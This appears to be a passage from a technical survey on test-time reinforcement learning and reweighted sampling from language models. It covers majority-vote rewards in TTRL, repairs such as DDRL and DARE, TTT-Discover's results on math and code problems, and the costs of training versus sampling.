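Zuo and colleagues introduced Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) in 2025 for questions with no checker. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how TTRL samples many responses to each question from the model and uses the most frequent final answer as the label. Responses that agree with the label get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and GRPO updates the model.

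The weight again comes from the base model itself, but unlike the power distribution's weight, it pools all responses that reach the same answer.

The method can't help when the most frequent answer is wrong. Suppose the second token in the four-response example is the final answer and x is correct. The majority answer is then y, with probability 82%. With exact steps and η = 0.5, training makes the model more certain of y, and the probability of x falls from 18% to 7.5% after two steps and 0.4% after eight.

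If the labels stayed fixed and questions did not affect one another, TTRL could at best make a single response as accurate as the original vote. Any further gain has to come from what the questions have in common. TTRL trains on a whole set of test questions together and recomputes the votes during training, so progress on one question can correct the label of another.

Yu and colleagues tested TTRL and their own repair, DDRL, on three mathematics benchmarks. Each cell shows accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500, in per cent:

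| Model | Before | TTRL | DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7, 28.6, 32.7 | 15.8, 48.9, 73.0 | 25.0, 52.9, 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.4, 24.5, 53.2 | 7.9, 40.7, 72.2 | 10.0, 42.2, 72.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6, 23.3, 48.6 | 10.0, 32.3, 63.7 | 13.3, 38.6, 67.6 |

TTRL improves all nine results, some of them greatly. Part of the gain probably comes from simple sharpening, since Karan and Du got a large gain on MATH500 just by lowering the temperature of a bigger model from the same family. AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of two or three points is less than one problem.

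In *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026), TTRL brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 73.0% on MATH-500 by training on the test questions without correct answers. GRPO brought the same model to 72.8% by training on the benchmark's training questions with correct answers. On GPQA, however, TTRL lowered the model's accuracy from 27.8% to 26.1%. Guessing scores 25% on these four-option questions, so the model's votes contained very little information about the correct answers.

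### Why errors grow, and two repairs

To see when a vote is reliable, Yu and colleagues drew 64 responses per question and grouped the answers by frequency. Very frequent answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those of medium frequency could be either.

GRPO makes these doubtful cases worse. If a share m of the responses agrees with the majority answer, each of them gets a normalised reward of √((1 − m)/m). This is 0.33 when 90% agree and 3 when only 10% do, so the push towards the majority answer is strongest when the vote is least certain. Giving rare successes more weight makes sense when the labels are correct, but when the labels come from voting, a low success rate only means that the model's answers vary. Removing the normalisation raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500.

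DDRL trains on 32 of the 64 responses. At most half of these have the majority answer, and the rest have the rarest answers. It assigns a fixed value of +1 to the majority responses and −1 to the rare ones. After this training, DDRL samples 128 responses per question from the model and uses ordinary fine-tuning to train it on a few of those that agree with the new majority.

Which part of the method helps most depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, selecting responses and fixing the values raised the average over the three benchmarks by 1.1 points, and the final fine-tuning added 5.9. For Llama, the first two parts added 4.4 points and the last added 0.1. The largest gain in the table therefore came more from imitating a second vote than from removing errors from the first.

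Du and colleagues object to majority voting because it discards everything except the winning answer and can reinforce an early mistake. Their method, DARE, rewards each answer according to its frequency divided by the model's average uncertainty while writing it. It also adds a bonus for rare but confident answers and drops the very rarest. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DARE reached 19.8% accuracy on AIME and 28.5% on GPQA, compared with 15.8% and 26.1% for TTRL. Models trained on one benchmark also improved on most of the others, so the training did more than reinforce particular answers.

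DARE can favor a correct minority answer only if the model is more confident when it is right. If the model in the example is equally uncertain about x and y, the bonus narrows the gap between their rewards but cannot reverse it. Narrowing the gap doesn't change the update, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, and with only two answers, only the order of their rewards affects the result. DARE therefore makes the same update as TTRL unless the model is confident enough in responses ending in x to reverse that order. It then makes the opposite update. DDRL would treat x as a rare mistake. Neither method uses outside evidence that x is correct.

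### Training on one problem to find one good solution

Voting is unnecessary when a program can measure how good a solution is. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on a single problem of this kind, such as making a piece of code run faster. They want one excellent solution and don't mind if the average attempt is poor. Their method, TTT-Discover, therefore replaces the average reward with

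log(average of exp(R/β) over the current model's attempts)

where R is the reward of an attempt. (The paper writes β for what is 1/β here.) A small β makes the objective depend mostly on the best attempts.

This quantity is log Z with the current model as the base model. Its gradient raises the log-probability of each attempt in proportion to exp(R/β), as imitating samples from the reweighted current model would. Each update is thus a partial version of the exact step described earlier, with η = 1/β. In practice, the update is only an estimate. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights come from small groups of attempts, that training skips groups in which all rewards are equal, and that a correction towards the original model changes the update further.

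A fixed β worked badly because a few large improvements dominated the updates early in training, and later improvements were too small to have much effect. TTT-Discover chooses β for each group of 64 attempts so that the reweighted group has a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats, from equal weights. Discarding half of the attempts and weighting the rest equally would give the same divergence. If one attempt has a higher reward than 63 equal ones, it gets 31% of the weight. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change the weights.

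Repeatedly updating a model can in principle go much further than selecting from a fixed one. If each update restricted the model to the better half of its current responses, 50 updates would leave only the best 1 in 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) of the original responses, whereas best-of-25,600 typically finds about the best 1 in 25,600. Actual updates are far smaller than this, and they help only if the network can generalise from its attempts to better ones.

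The method also stores earlier solutions and prompts the model to improve on them. It prioritizes starting points that have led to high rewards or that it has rarely tried. Each attempt has its own prompt, and therefore its own base distribution, so no single weight function describes the whole search.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the open model gpt-oss-120b, with 50 updates of 512 attempts each, and compared the best result with best-of-25,600 from the same model:

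| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
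| TriMul code on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AHC058 scheduling contest, million points (higher is better) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |

TTT-Discover set records on four of these five problems. It did not beat the best human entry on a second code-speed contest. Its TriMul code is 15% faster than the best human version, while its contest score is only 0.005% above the earlier AI system's. Simple repeated sampling alone broke the old record on the Erdős problem. A run costs about $500, or two cents per attempt.

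Yuksekgonul and colleagues then removed parts of the method on TriMul:

| Training objective | Reuses earlier solutions | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | yes | 1,203 |
| Exponential, fixed β | yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | no | 5,274 |
| Average reward | no | 5,329 |
| No training | no | 5,352 |

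Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference, and it works with a frozen model. Training without reuse achieved almost nothing. With reuse, training on the exponential objective cut the time by a further 42%, while training on the average reward barely helped. These results come from single runs on one problem, and better settings might have improved the weaker versions.

### Successors and broken records

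Two papers from October 2026 build on TTT-Discover. Feng and colleagues worry that concentrating on high rewards means abandoning promising directions too soon. Their method, CURIO, adds a small network that learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change from token to token. When the model samples a token other than the most likely one, the update includes a bonus that grows with the network's prediction error.

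Each method was run three times. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average bound on the Erdős problem was 0.381091 for best-of-25,600, 0.380995 for TTT-Discover and 0.380932 for CURIO. The advantage of training was less consistent in removing noise from biological data. On one of the two test sets, TTT-Discover scored 0.647 with the 8-billion model, while SimpleTES, a search method that kept the model frozen, scored 0.712. With a 14-billion model, TTT-Discover scored slightly higher than SimpleTES, 0.701 to 0.697.

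*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu et al., 2026) reduces the cost by dividing the work between two models. A small model proposes a change in plain language, and a large frozen model turns it into a complete program. Training updates only the small model. On a problem of packing irregular shapes, the two-model method scored 83.2 with gpt-oss-120b as the large model. Training gpt-oss-120b directly scored 83.7, but the two-model method cost about 58% less. With the stronger GLM-5.2 as the frozen model, the score rose to 91.9, above the best human solution at 89.1.

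The stronger model alone does not seem to explain that result. OpenEvolve, which prompts a frozen model with earlier solutions, reached 78.4 with GLM-5.2. But OpenEvolve had 500 attempts and the trained system had 3,840, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

Later work has beaten at least two of TTT-Discover's records. SimpleTES reached 849.33 million points on AHC058 with a smaller model, and Jiang and colleagues then reached 850.08 million. On TriMul, Jiang and colleagues measured 1,129 microseconds for their own code and 1,131 for an earlier system, compared with 1,161 for TTT-Discover, although software versions can change such timings a little. On the two mathematical bounds, CURIO averaged 0.380880 and 1.50315 with a 235-billion-parameter model, slightly worse than TTT-Discover's results.

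All these systems depend on partial credit. If every attempt fails and gets a reward of zero, all the weights are equal and the update is zero. With a 0/1 reward, training on the problem itself cannot begin until the model has found a solution, as in Foster and colleagues' proof. Yuksekgonul and colleagues name sparse and 0/1 rewards as the most important direction for future work. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, avoided this problem by generating easier versions of each problem and training on those first.

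### What a limited class of targets can save

Any advantage of updating parameters over a general search has to come from the structure of the model, which makes some distributions easier to reach than others. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* turns this idea into a theorem. The sampler queries approximate prefix values, as in the paper's lower bound, but it also knows a finite class F of distributions that contains the target. For responses of n tokens from a vocabulary of fixed size, about

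n · √(log |F|)

queries are then enough, where |F| is the number of distributions in the class. Without such a class, the minimum is roughly n². For n = 1,000 and a class of e¹⁰⁰ distributions, the two figures are 10,000 and one million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A simpler algorithm shows where most of the saving comes from. It samples a response token by token from the average of all the distributions in the class. At each step, it compares the average's probability for the next prefix with the estimate from the approximate values, which is accurate to within a factor of R. If the estimate is at least 2R times the average, the target must give that prefix at least twice its average probability. At most half of the distributions in the class can do so, so the algorithm discards the others and starts again with the average of those that remain.

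Each surprise at least halves the class, so at most log₂|F| can occur. Once surprises become rare, the average is close enough to the target for rejection sampling to work with few draws. This version needs about n · log|F| queries. The full algorithm gets the square root by continuing from the prefix where the surprise occurred. It keeps several partial responses and copies or drops them, as sequential Monte Carlo does. The random errors from successive halvings partly cancel.

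The theorem's bound is smaller than n² only when log|F| is well below n². No one knows whether n · √(log|F|) is the best possible bound, because the proven minimum is only about √(log|F|), which is 10 queries in the numerical example.

Repeatedly revising the average resembles training a model on feedback from the test problem, but the algorithm compares every distribution in the class, and no computer can list e¹⁰⁰ of them. A real network would have to be able to represent the target, and gradient updates would have to find it. The theorem assumes the target can be represented and uses exhaustive elimination instead of gradient updates to find it.

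## How the three uses differ

Constrained decoding, posterior inference and test-time reinforcement learning all start from a base model and a weight function, so many of the same samplers work for all three. Which one to use depends on what the weight reveals during generation and on what the user will do with the output. The table gives the typical case of each:

| | Constrained decoding | Posterior inference | Test-time reinforcement learning |
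|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weight comes from | A rule, such as a grammar or a type checker | A learned reward model, a classifier or a judge | Trials on the problem, or votes among the model's own answers |
| Can one check it on a prefix? | Usually | Only through an estimated prefix value | Usually only at the end |
| Can it be wrong? | Not about the rule itself | Yes | Measured scores seldom, votes often |
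| What the user wants | One valid answer, sometimes a faithful distribution | A faithful distribution or one good answer | The best answer ever found, or better answers to a set of questions |
| Do the model's parameters change? | No | No | Often |
| Measure of success | Share of valid and correct responses, distance from the target | Distance from the target, true quality | Best score found, accuracy |

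### Early checks and wrong weights

Checking prefixes can greatly reduce computation. For the prompt with ten independent items, checking each item as soon as the model finishes it reduces the work from about 28 million lists to about 56 items.

Rohatgi and colleagues observe that work on constrained decoding mostly applies the rule itself to unfinished text instead of training a value estimate. This avoids the training but introduces the distortion that masking causes. A reward model for complete responses cannot be applied to unfinished text in this way, so guided generation needs estimated prefix values. Training a value network makes sense if the same reward will be used for many prompts. For a single new problem, there are no earlier completions to learn from, and every label requires a trial.

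How strongly to select depends on whether the weight can be wrong. A user can enforce a grammar absolutely, but selecting more and more strongly on a learned reward eventually leads to over-optimisation. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives this in a simplified mathematical model, where the error falls and then rises as the number of samples grows if the reward is sufficiently misaligned.

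A measured score can also leave out something the user cares about. The TriMul code that Yuksekgonul and colleagues obtained passed its correctness tests, but the contest's organisers pointed out that its use of 16-bit numbers for intermediate values, though allowed by the rules, could cause numerical problems in full workloads. The reward also measured speed on only one type of chip, the H100. The code happened to be fast on others too, taking 2,198 microseconds on an A100 against 4,531 for the best human entry. In the contest where the method failed to beat the best human, the training reward was measured on Nvidia chips, while the final test ran on AMD chips.

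### Sampling against maximising

A software tester who wants varied inputs needs samples from the target distribution. Someone who wants one fast program needs the target only as a way to find high rewards, so a method can deliberately depart from it, for example by returning its best particle instead of drawing one at random. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues choose an earlier solution to build on, they consider the highest reward it has led to, whereas previous work used the average.

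The two goals also differ in how accurately one must learn an unknown reward. In *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) study a learner that repeatedly chooses a response and observes a noisy reward. They compare the usual goal of finding the highest-reward response with that of sampling from the exponential target. For the sampling goal, the loss in each round is β times the KL divergence from the target, which equals the shortfall in the regularised objective J.

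An error of 0.1 in the estimated rewards can make a maximiser choose a response whose reward is 0.1 below the best available. Suppose a sampler with β = 1 should give two responses equal probability but overestimates the reward of one by 0.1. It gives that response a probability of 52.5% instead of 50%, and its loss is 0.00125. Halving the error halves the maximiser's possible loss and divides the sampler's loss by four.

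After t trials, the error is typically proportional to 1/√t. The maximiser's losses over K rounds then add up to about √K in the worst case, and the sampler's to about log K. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh prove bounds of this kind for several standard models. The sampler's advantage shrinks as β gets smaller, because a target with a very small β is nearly a maximiser. Ignoring constants, their bound for the sampler is the smaller of √(K · log K) and (log K)/β. The second expression is smaller only after about 650 rounds at β = 0.1 and about 117,000 at β = 0.01.

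These results are stated in reward trials and assume the learner can sample exactly from the base model reweighted by its current estimate. Foster and colleagues showed that this sampling can itself require a very large number of draws.

### When search finds less reward than sampling

A search method does not always find higher rewards than a sampler, even when both have exact prefix values. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples. The first, described earlier, uses the reward itself as the weight, and the second uses the exponential weight.

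Responses are again strings of 20 zeros and ones, all equally likely under the base model. Every string that opens with 1 has a reward of 1/2. A string that opens with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.08, rewards of 1/2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 512, 262,000 and 1. Only one in 1,024 strings that open with 0 has the large weight, so the prefix value is about 257 after an opening 0 and 512 after an opening 1.

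By the tenth digit, a beam search that keeps at most 512 prefixes has dropped every prefix that starts with 0, and it returns a string with a reward of 1/2. A sampler that follows the same values starts with 0 a third of the time, and when it does, it almost always gets a reward of 1. Its average reward is 0.67, and the best of ten samples has a reward of 1 with probability 98%.

Whether greedy search or the sampler gets the higher reward depends on β. At β = 0.07, the prefix values are about 1,560 after an opening 0 and 1,270 after an opening 1, so greedy search now opens with 0. It gets a reward of 1, while the sampler averages 0.78. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is always better at finding high rewards.

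Beam search fails at β = 0.08 because the prefix value is an average over the base model's continuations, while finding the maximum depends on the best continuation. If each prefix were scored by the highest reward any of its continuations can reach, beam search would find the optimum at any width. But the usual way to learn values is to average the outcomes of sampled completions, which does not estimate that highest reward.

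*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) defines a score between the two, the expected highest reward among N draws from a prefix. In the example, this score is always 1/2 for an opening 1. For an opening 0, it is 0.09 with 100 draws and 0.62 with 1,000. The better opening therefore depends on how much computation is left, which the ordinary prefix value leaves out.

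### When updating the parameters pays

Sampling from a reweighted frozen model requires the full sampling computation for every response. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes fine-tuning as a way to amortise this computation by training the model to produce the target distribution directly. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, likewise describe it as doing the work of inference during training instead of for each input.

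Suppose each sample takes C draws from the frozen model. Training takes as much computation as T draws, once, and lowers the cost of each later sample to c draws. For n samples, the frozen model costs nC and the trained model costs T + nc. Training is cheaper when

n > T/(C − c)

As an invented example, let C = 1,000, c = 50 and T = 1.9 million. Training then breaks even after 2,000 samples. Perfect training, with c = 1, would lower the break-even point only to about 1,900. If the frozen model needed 100 draws per sample instead of 1,000, the break-even point would rise to 38,000. In this example, the break-even point therefore depends much more on how many draws the frozen model needs than on how close training comes to perfection.

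Training rarely reaches the target exactly, so the average number of draws per accepted response, c, can exceed 1. Murphy notes that fine-tuned models satisfy hard constraints only on average. Rejection sampling can correct this if the user weights each response by p(y) · w(y) divided by its probability under the trained model. Then c is the largest ratio of the target probability to the trained model's probability.

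Only samples with the same weight function count towards n, whereas a sampler can multiply in another weight immediately. Dai and Du consider this a main advantage of keeping the components separate, but warn that it works only if the components are accurate, have compatible scales and leave a distribution one can sample from.

By the formula, training saves compute on a single sample if T is less than C − c, which can happen on a hard problem. If the frozen model in the invented example needed ten million draws to find one good solution, training that took the equivalent of 1.9 million draws would save compute on the first sample.

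Real experiments rarely measure C. On TriMul, none of the frozen model's 25,600 attempts was as fast as the trained system's code. If one attempt in 8,500 were that fast, 25,600 attempts would still fail to produce one about 5% of the time, so this result alone shows only that C is probably above 8,500. The large gap in speed suggests that C is far higher. But best-of-25,600 is not the most efficient alternative to training, since a frozen model can also reuse earlier solutions.

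The formula also leaves out the value of a solution. A company may run a faster program millions of times, and a mathematician needs to prove a theorem only once, so spending heavily on one such result can be reasonable even if the updated model is never useful again.

According to *NanoProof* (2026), the theorem prover AlphaProof used 80,000 TPU-days (days of work by one of Google's AI chips) for its main reinforcement learning run and 500 more for each problem on which it trained at test time. At that rate, training at test time on a benchmark of 244 problems takes 122,000 TPU-days, more than the main run. Few problems justify 500 TPU-days, so it makes sense to try methods that need less compute first and train only on the problems that remain.

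### Cases that cross the lines

A proof checker enforces a hard rule, as a grammar does, but it can confirm success only on a finished proof. In Lean, a widely used checker, a proof consists of steps called tactics, each of which turns a goal into simpler goals or closes it. Lean can reject a faulty tactic immediately, but it cannot in general determine whether the remaining goals are provable. For example, a prover could try to show that 2 ≤ 5 by showing that 2 ≤ 7 and 7 ≤ 5. Lean accepts this step because it is valid, even though 7 ≤ 5 is false.

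A grammar's parser would mask a token that leads to such a dead end. Lean's check on prefixes is weaker, but *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses it to reward individual tactics during training. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, this raised the share of problems one prover solved within 64 attempts by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for GRPO that rewarded only the finished proof.

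A prover needs an estimate to tell a promising goal from a hopeless one, and that estimate can be wrong even though the final check is exact. *Reap* (2026) trains a network to predict how many more tactics a successful proof will take. Unlike with the prefix value, a goal that the model rarely proves can score well if its few successful proofs are short. Counting tactics also led later versions of the model to increasingly pack several operations into one tactic, so part of the apparent saving came from larger steps.

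A proof checker can also correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement. Murphy describes how AlphaProof uses a language model to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. If the translation changes the meaning, a valid proof does not answer the original question. Unit tests have a similar weakness, since a program can pass all of them and still fail on other inputs.

*ProofOptimizer* (2025) combines a hard rule with a graded reward. It starts from a correct proof and tries to shorten it. If Lean accepts the new proof, the reward is the fraction by which it is shorter, and otherwise the reward is zero. Any valid shortening earns partial credit, which avoids the usual difficulty with 0/1 rewards. One version of the method trains the model at test time on the proofs it has to shorten.

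Under the exponential target, however, this reward does not enforce validity. An invalid proof has a weight of exp(0) = 1, the same as a valid proof of the original length. At β = 0.1, a valid proof that is 40% shorter has a weight of exp(4), about 55. If the base model writes a thousand invalid proofs for every valid one this short, the target is still about 95% invalid. To exclude invalid proofs, the target would have to give a weight of 0 to proofs that Lean rejects. In practice, not doing so causes little harm at the final step, because the user can check all the candidates and keep the shortest valid one.

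The division between frozen and trained models is not strict either. In the two-model method of Jiang and colleagues, the large model's parameters stay fixed, but its prompts change as the small model learns, so the distribution of complete solutions changes.
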